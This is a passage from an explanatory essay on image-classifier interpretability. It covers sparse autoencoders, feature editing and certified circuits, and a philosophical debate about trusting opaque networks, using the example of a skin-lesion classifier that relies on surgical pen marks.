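The first sum measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features in use, and λ sets its weight. Programmers usually fix the length of every dictionary column at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the columns larger and the strengths smaller.

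In the example above, a car gives activations of (1, 1). The dictionary can rebuild them from a left-facing dog, (1, 0), and a right-facing dog, (0, 1), each with a strength of 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the dictionary also contains a car feature, (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone can rebuild the activations with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the loss to about 0.14. So if cars are common enough in the photographs, training will tend to give them their own feature.

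The penalty also slightly distorts the result. Lowering the car's strength from 1.41 to 1.36 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but reduces the loss to 0.139. A variant called a top-k autoencoder avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

The autoencoder receives no labels such as "car", so a researcher has to interpret each feature from photographs and visualisations, as they would a unit. The researcher also chooses the dictionary size and the penalty strength, and both affect which features the autoencoder learns.

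Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network in which Cammarata and colleagues had found the ten curve units. The learned features included more curve detectors, some for orientations in the gaps between the known units. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into features with fewer meanings. The new curve detectors are useful evidence for the method because earlier research had already identified the gaps.

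*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) revisits the same curves and questions whether separate detectors are the right parts. Orientation is continuous, but an autoencoder of this kind gives each range of angles its own feature. The paper instead uses blocks, which are groups of features that switch on together. A block can represent an angle θ by several numbers, such as cos θ and sin θ, that change smoothly as the curve rotates. One block covered all the orientations.

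The block also helped to explain why some curve units respond to two orientations 180 degrees apart. The researchers found that these units draw on a second pattern in the block, which completes two cycles in a full turn. Like cos 2θ and sin 2θ, this pattern has the same values at θ and θ + 180°.

The ten units still respond to curves as originally described. But ten detectors, a longer list from a dictionary and a single block are quite different descriptions of the same layer. Researchers haven't settled what the basic parts are, even for the best-studied features of an image classifier.

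### Editing a classifier through its features

Ablation can test both single units and features learned by an autoencoder. *SALVE* used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise ten categories, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. A sparse autoencoder learned features from the network's averaged channels just before the output layer. One feature was dominant for most images of churches and another for most images of golf balls.

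The method then changes the output weights permanently. If c is a feature's dictionary value for a channel, each weight from that channel becomes

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α × |c|),

where α sets the strength of the edit. Using a plus sign instead of the minus strengthens the feature. If c is 0.5, an edit with α = 1 halves the weight, and one with α = 2 removes it.

The unedited network classified a picture containing both a church and a golf ball as a church. Weakening the church feature changed the answer to golf ball, as did strengthening the golf ball feature. On the test pictures, weakening the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other categories.

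One feature responded to tower-like shapes in two categories: churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, perhaps because churches have other distinctive features, such as stained glass. Weakening the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, an effect its name, "tower", does not suggest.

*SALVE* also estimates how much editing a category can withstand. The critical strength is the value of α at which the category's score, excluding its bias, falls to zero. Suppose two channels contribute 3 and 1 to the score and have dictionary values of 0.5 and 0.1. While both weights are shrinking, the score is 4 − 1.6α, which would reach zero at α = 2.5. But the first weight reaches zero at α = 2 and can't fall further, so the true critical strength is 10. The simple estimate is therefore a lower bound.

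These edits show that the features influence the network's output, but they explain little of how it recognises a church. The autoencoder takes as input the last activations before the output, when the network has already done most of its computation. With only ten categories, a feature that is active for nearly all churches may largely duplicate the church score. In a test on 100 categories, categories shared more features, and edits affected other categories more. Two existing editing methods suppressed a chosen category about as well as these edits did.

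### Finding circuits automatically

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units, but they spent months. Automatic methods are much faster. The researcher collects pictures that represent a concept, such as crocodiles, and a program scores the network's channels or connections by how much they contribute on those pictures. The program then removes all but the highest-scoring ones. If the reduced network still recognises crocodiles, the remaining parts are the proposed crocodile circuit.

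Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, used this approach on polysemantic units. For a filter that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders, they extracted one circuit that preserved its response to the terriers and another for the cylinders. Any two sets of pictures might give somewhat different circuits, so they also extracted circuits from random halves of the combined pictures. These circuits were largely the same, which supports the view that the filter's two responses depend on different connections.

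They got a similar result for a filter in AlexNet that appears to detect concentric circles. Different corner angles activated it through separate circuits, so even a unit with one apparent meaning can combine several simpler steps.

The random halves gave a stable result for one filter, but the circuits for whole categories often change with the example pictures. Anani and colleagues add that a circuit based on pictures of crocodiles on land may fail on crocodiles in water. If it does, the circuit may be detecting the riverbank as well as the animal.

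### Certified Circuits

To address this, Anani and colleagues developed a voting procedure that works with any automatic method. For image classifiers, it has these steps:

1. Start with 50 pictures of one category.
2. Delete each picture with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Run the circuit-finding method on the remaining pictures and record the channels it selects.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
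5. Include a channel if it appears in more than 95 percent of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than 95 percent, and otherwise mark it as undecided.

The final circuit contains only the included channels. The program applies a statistical correction to reach 99.9 percent confidence with a finite number of runs. It reuses each picture's scores, so all 1,000 runs together take only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run.

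The guarantee concerns edits to the original set of pictures, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one picture. With a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of edits it covers is

radius = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

If someone edits r pictures, a run has probability pʳ of deleting all of them, in which case the edits don't affect that run. The share of runs that select a channel can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A channel whose share started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula.

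With a threshold of 0.9 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the result is log(0.6)/log(0.9) = 4.85, so the radius is 4. After four edits, the share could drop from 0.9 to about 0.56 at worst, which is still a majority. After five, it could drop to 0.49.

This argument proves less than the paper's theorem states. According to the theorem, an included channel remains included after any edits within the radius. The proof shows only that a majority of runs still select the channel, but the procedure includes it only if the share of runs is above the threshold. Suppose a method selects a channel unless the set contains a cartoon. With no cartoons, every run selects the channel and the procedure includes it. If someone adds two cartoons, a run selects the channel only when it deletes both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is below the threshold, so the channel becomes undecided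 and drops out of the circuit, although two edits are well within the radius of 4.

The settings for image classifiers give a radius of only 1. Larger radii require more deletions, which can leave too few pictures to find a circuit. With 1,000 pictures per category instead of 50, the procedure worked well even at a radius of 59.

### What the ResNet results measure

Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 categories in a ResNet-101. They set every channel outside a category's circuit to zero and measured how often the network still classified that category's pictures correctly. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs to find the circuits, then tested them on other collections too. The table gives the best score over all circuit sizes.

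| Test pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside the network's categories | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the best certified circuits kept 34 percent of the channels on average, compared with 70 percent for ordinary ones. Certified circuits also did better than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 runs, so the strict threshold contributed to the improvement. In a vision transformer, however, the scores of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

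The circuits can probably do better than the whole network because each one only had to recognise its own category. The crocodile circuit lacks many channels that raise the scores for other animals, so those scores are less likely to exceed the score for "crocodile". A circuit that answered "crocodile" for every picture would score 100 percent on this test. To rule that out, the researchers would also have to run the circuit on pictures of other things and count how often it wrongly answered "crocodile".

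The last row of the table reinforces this concern, because none of the network's categories is correct for a picture in ImageNet-O, so a score of 98 percent on it cannot measure correct recognition. The ImageNet scores are also limited because Anani and colleagues measured them on the same pictures they had used to find the circuits.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a similar effect. Its category circuits needed a median of 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the unpruned network's score. At their best, with about 13 percent of the connections, they typically scored almost twice as high as the unpruned network. The researchers suggest that the complete network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, a circuit without the competing pathways omits part of how the network reaches its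 decision.

Even a perfectly stable circuit can be a wrong explanation. A program that always selected the first ten channels would give the same circuit for any set of pictures. In Anani and colleagues' example of digital watches, the included channels responded to watch faces, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. If the complete network uses wrists to recognise watches, a circuit that leaves them out describes the network less accurately, even though it better describes what a watch is. Someone looking for flaws in the network would want to know that it uses wrists.

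### How much of a network researchers have explained

The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, less than 1 percent of InceptionV1's 6.8 million. The ten curve units are an even smaller share of the network's roughly 7,000 units. Researchers have sorted many other early units into families and described some later circuits, such as those for dog heads and cars, but in much less detail. They have no comparable account of how the whole network chooses among its 1,000 categories.

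These fractions may exaggerate the remaining work. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basic function of the curve units at first glance and spent the months on details. Some findings may also apply across networks. Olah and colleagues found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, although they call the evidence for a general pattern anecdotal. However, early layers are the easiest to study because they are close to the pixels and respond to features that are simple to vary. Researchers can easily draw a curve at a chosen angle, but they can't vary a concept like "church" as precisely.

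## Whether using a network well requires understanding its inner workings

Doctors and astronomers already use large image classifiers, though researchers have traced the workings of only a small part of any such network. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can use a network well without knowing how it works. The answer depends partly on the user's aim. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* argues that opacity interferes with only a narrow set of scientific goals. It cites the statistician Leo Breiman, who contrasted models that give a simple picture of how variables are related with models that only have to predict well. This contrast is less clear in medicine, where a network can predict well for a reason unrelated to the disease.

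### A classifier that relies on pen marks

Dermatologists photograph skin lesions through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and sometimes lay a ruler beside the lesion or draw around it in ink. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) checked the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a public collection for training classifiers. They found ruler marks in 3,445 images, ink in 621 and dark borders in 9,187. They warn that networks may mistake such marks for signs of disease.

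Some networks respond to surgical ink marks on the skin. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested a CNN approved in Europe as a medical device. The ink raised the network's scores for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and caused more false alarms on harmless moles, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

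*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues in which coloured patches had the opposite effect. Their classifier treated the patches as a sign that a lesion was benign, so adding patches to pictures of malignant lesions led to significantly more misdiagnoses. *CAMEO* (2026) cites a more extreme result from Bissoto and colleagues, whose classifiers remained accurate even after the researchers removed the lesions from the photographs.

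A network that detects ink rather than melanoma can still pass a test. Suppose a hospital has photographs of 1,000 lesions, 100 of them melanomas and 900 harmless moles. Doctors have outlined 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the moles in pen. A classifier that labels a lesion melanoma whenever it detects ink gets 80 melanomas and 810 moles right, so its accuracy is 89 percent. At a clinic with the same mix of lesions and no pen marks, its accuracy rises to 90 percent, but it misses every melanoma. If doctors there marked every lesion, its accuracy would fall to 10 percent.

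### Implementation black boxes and link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan distinguishes between understanding a model and using it to understand something else, such as a disease. She argues that people can use a neural network to understand a disease even if much of the network remains obscure.

An *implementation black box* hides how a program carries out a step. One program might compute the factorial of 4 by working out the factorial of 3 and multiplying it by 4. Another might start with 1 and multiply by 2, then by 3, then by 4. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials needs the right answer but doesn't need to know which method produced it.

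Sullivan extends the point to a whole model, the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard stand for two groups of people. If fewer than 30 percent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and the process repeats until no coin moves. The board ends up segregated. A person doesn't need to follow each coin or know which programming language the simulation uses to learn from this that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation.

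However, the simulation shows only that preferences could cause segregation. Philosophers call this a *how-possibly explanation*. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence about why people move, which they did not collect until years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*. In her view, it is the main limit on what people can understand with a model.

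To support this, she compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. The link is strong in this case because medical research has established how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and doctors already use appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. The network can therefore help them understand and explain why a lesion needs attention. Its training photographs showed mostly white skin, so this applies to a limited population.

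The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network that predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because so many people are tested for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are not causes of disease.

The link between results and theory is weakest for a network that predicted from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight. Its developers said the results supported a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also responded to grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

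Sullivan accepts that people can gain very little understanding from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because engineers know how they trained and tested the networks, and saliency maps can show when a network relies on something irrelevant, such as snow in pictures of wolves.

The pen-mark classifier exposes a gap in the melanoma example because it doesn't use the visible differences between melanomas and moles, even though the medical evidence for those differences remains strong. Evidence about skin cancer can't establish the link between a network and the disease without some evidence about what that network responds to. Sullivan could judge the classifier unsuitable after looking at its saliency maps, but she would then be relying on knowledge of the network as well as the disease.

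### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that a weak link limits understanding, but they deny that ignorance of the network is harmless. They first object to the comparison with factorials, because a factorial has a short definition that gives the answer for every whole number, and nobody has a comparable definition for recognising handwritten digits. People have the right answers only for labelled examples, a tiny fraction of the possible images. Schelling's model is also a poor comparison, because he chose its rules and could state them in a sentence or two.

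Räz and Beisbart add that researchers don't fully understand why networks succeed on new images. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels on training images, and networks that normally generalise well memorised the wrong labels. Since the same kind of network can memorise or generalise, its design alone doesn't explain why it does well on new images. If nobody knows why a network's predictions are correct, those predictions may depend on accidental features of the data.

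Much of the dispute comes from different uses of "understanding". Sullivan does not commit to a definition, and gives credit for how-possibly explanations and for patterns that suggest further research. Räz and Beisbart are mainly concerned with *explanatory understanding*, which requires a nearly correct account of why something actually happens. They accept that an opaque network can provide a weaker kind, such as knowledge of which symptoms tend to occur together. Sullivan accepts that Deep Patient cannot yet explain why a particular patient became ill.

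Even when they use the stronger meaning, they disagree about how researchers can establish the link. Sullivan thinks researchers do this mostly by looking outside the network, through clinical trials, further statistical models and other research on the subject. Räz and Beisbart reply that knowledge of the link can't be neatly separated from knowledge of the network, because discovering which features a network uses both reduces link uncertainty and helps us understand the network better.

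The pen-mark classifier supports Räz and Beisbart here, but it also shows that little knowledge of the network may be enough. A researcher could digitally erase the ink from the photographs and run the classifier again. If the melanoma scores fall sharply, the researcher has learned that the output depends on the ink, which is a fact about the learned function. They can then reject the classifier without understanding the learned algorithm, such as which filters detect ink or how later layers use the result.

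### Sullivan's reply to Tamir and Shech

Sullivan's later paper, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), moves closer to this position. In it, Sullivan answers the philosophers Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, who compare a model to a map. The colour of the ink doesn't affect what a map represents, but the way its lines connect does. Tamir and Shech conclude that some details of a network are mere implementation, while others need a separate account of when they can be ignored.

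Sullivan replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what someone wants to understand. Even the programming language could matter to someone studying why networks fail in use. A user must always know what task the program performs. How it performs the task counts as implementation, which for a trained network includes the learned weights. But Sullivan accepts that how important each feature is to a network's output often matters for reducing link uncertainty. How much else a user must know about the network varies from case to case.

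One of her examples is a highly accurate network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which they were, because of the treatment hospitals already gave them. A doctor who used the scores to decide who needed treatment could have made a fatal mistake, because the scores reflected the risk with that treatment and the doctor needed to know the risk without it. The pen-mark classifier has the same fault, since it detects which lesions a doctor has already found suspicious.

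Tamir and Shech also suggest that machine learning helps people understand relationships within the data, but that they shouldn't expect it to provide causal explanations. Sullivan finds this too narrow, because a pattern in the data can lead researchers to an explanation that they then test by other means. The pen marks fit both views, since the relationship between ink and melanoma is real in the hospital's photographs, but showing that it reflects what doctors do rather than a property of the tumours would take further research.

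### Using a network to find hypotheses

Whether a misleading pattern does any harm depends on what people do with it. Duede draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they show that the ideas are correct. He argues that a network's opacity is harmless in discovery, because scientists justify the ideas by other means.

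His clearest example is from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a connection between a knot's geometric measurements and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for chance. Using gradients, they found that three measurements mattered most. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof's validity does not depend on how they arrived at the conjecture.

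Geophysicists also trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur, a subject where proof is impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen place with an aftershock above one without. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. They then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation. Whether those quantities belong in a theory depends on the usual standards of physics, not on whether the network represents them internally.

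Duede thinks medical diagnosis is different. When a doctor treats a network's output as a finding, someone has to justify it, and Duede thinks this generally requires knowing how the network reached it. Accuracy on new test images gives some support, but in his view less than most disciplines demand.

This distinction fits the pen-mark classifier. A research team that used it to look for new signs of melanoma would waste some time before noticing the ink. A clinic that used it for diagnosis could send patients home with untreated cancer. But Duede's standard for diagnosis may be too strict. If a different classifier performed well on thousands of unmarked lesions from many clinics, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, doctors would have a strong reason to rely on it even if nobody could describe its steps. Duede acknowledges that a theory of reliability might justify this reliance, but he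 wrote in 2022 that nobody had established one.

### Trust based on reliability

In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory for computer simulations called *computational reliabilism*. According to this view, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, even if the person can't follow the process. In *Beyond Transparency* (2026), Durán extends the theory to neural networks and compares them to microscopes. People trust a microscope because of the optics used to design it, the observer's skill and the scientific community's ability to check what the observer reports.

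Durán holds that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases. He rejects a crude version of reliabilism, under which the pen-mark classifier's 89 percent accuracy would be enough to approve it. Evidence of reliability includes technical tests, the use of expert knowledge in building the system, and debate among scientists about its results.

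Durán argues that accuracy alone is weak grounds for trusting a network, using the example of a CNN that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to label faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". It achieved an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still concludes that nobody is justified in believing the network's labels, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the system incorporated no research on the subject.

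Networks that classify skin lesions also need to be tested on an appropriate range of cases, because performance on one kind of image can be a poor guide to performance on another. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, a CNN correctly classified 79.7 percent of 350 lesions from dermoscopic images and 68.9 percent from ordinary close-ups. It missed 8 of 106 melanomas on the dermoscopic images and 38 on the close-ups.

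Durán's theory would therefore rule out the pen-mark classifier as long as someone tested it on unmarked lesions. The theory doesn't ensure that anyone will think to run that test. Dermatologists know that ink is not a symptom, but they may not suspect that a network has learned to rely on it, and a saliency map could prompt them to check.

Durán doubts that looking inside a network can justify its outputs, because it is circular to use the network's own functions to justify their results. This is a fair objection to treating an explanation as proof that a diagnosis is correct. The objection is weaker when the explanation counts against the network, because it isn't circular to distrust a diagnosis after discovering that it depends on ink.

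### Black-hole imaging and the current debate

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) build on Sullivan and Durán and try to specify when scientists can trust an opaque method. Their main case is the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world to make images of black holes. The dishes collect only part of the signal, so algorithms fill in the gaps. The telescope also collects data faster than researchers can analyse them, which makes neural networks attractive.

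Doboszewski and Elder propose these conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of realistic possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- They first test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- If they go beyond that domain, the results agree with those of independent methods.

Some see little need to make a network explainable if it meets the relevant conditions. In a search for asteroids in Hubble images, for example, volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 new candidates, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody had to explain the network, but the scientists' check was important because nearly a third of the candidates did not pass it.

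Doboszewski and Elder worry most about the opacity of simulations that people wrote. These simulations model hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. No single model satisfied all 11 observational constraints, and the scientists couldn't tell whether the cause was the physics, a measurement or a numerical error. The imaging method PRIMO learned from 30,720 snapshots of such simulations, so it could inherit their faults. PRIMO's current version does not use a deep neural network, and making its learning procedure more transparent would not correct the simulations.

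For skin lesions, checking that the training data are varied would reveal that the hospital's photographs include too few marked moles and unmarked melanomas. The requirement of agreement needs more care, because two networks trained on the same photographs might agree only because both had learned to detect ink. A biopsy would be an independent check. Doboszewski and Elder also note that the stakes are lower in astronomy than in healthcare or criminal justice. A defendant may have a right to know the reason for a decision, even if the system that made it is reliable.

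### Which kinds of opacity are harmless

The positions differ less about software than about what a network has learned.

| Position | Not knowing how the software works | Not knowing what the output depends on | Not knowing the learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | Harmless if the details don't affect the question | Harmful if it leaves the link uncertain | Usually harmless |
| Räz and Beisbart | Harmless if the calculation is correct | Harmful for explanation | Harmful for explanation |
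| Duede | Not discussed separately | Harmless in discovery, harmful in justification | Harmless in discovery, harmful in justification |
| Durán | Harmless with enough evidence of reliability | Harmless with enough evidence of reliability | Harmless with enough evidence of reliability |
| Doboszewski and Elder | Harmful if nobody can tell why a simulation fails | Harmless under their conditions | Harmless under their conditions |

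The pen-mark classifier causes the most trouble in the middle column. Durán's evidence and Doboszewski and Elder's conditions can justify trust without a full account of what the output depends on, but only if the tests happen to cover the feature that misleads the network. A clinic's safest course is to test broadly and also search deliberately for such features.

A doctor can ignore how a library resizes a photograph only if the library does it correctly, which users can easily forget to check. Even a lesion classifier that had learned to ignore ink and rulers could fail if the software squashed its images, as happened in the fetal ultrasound study.
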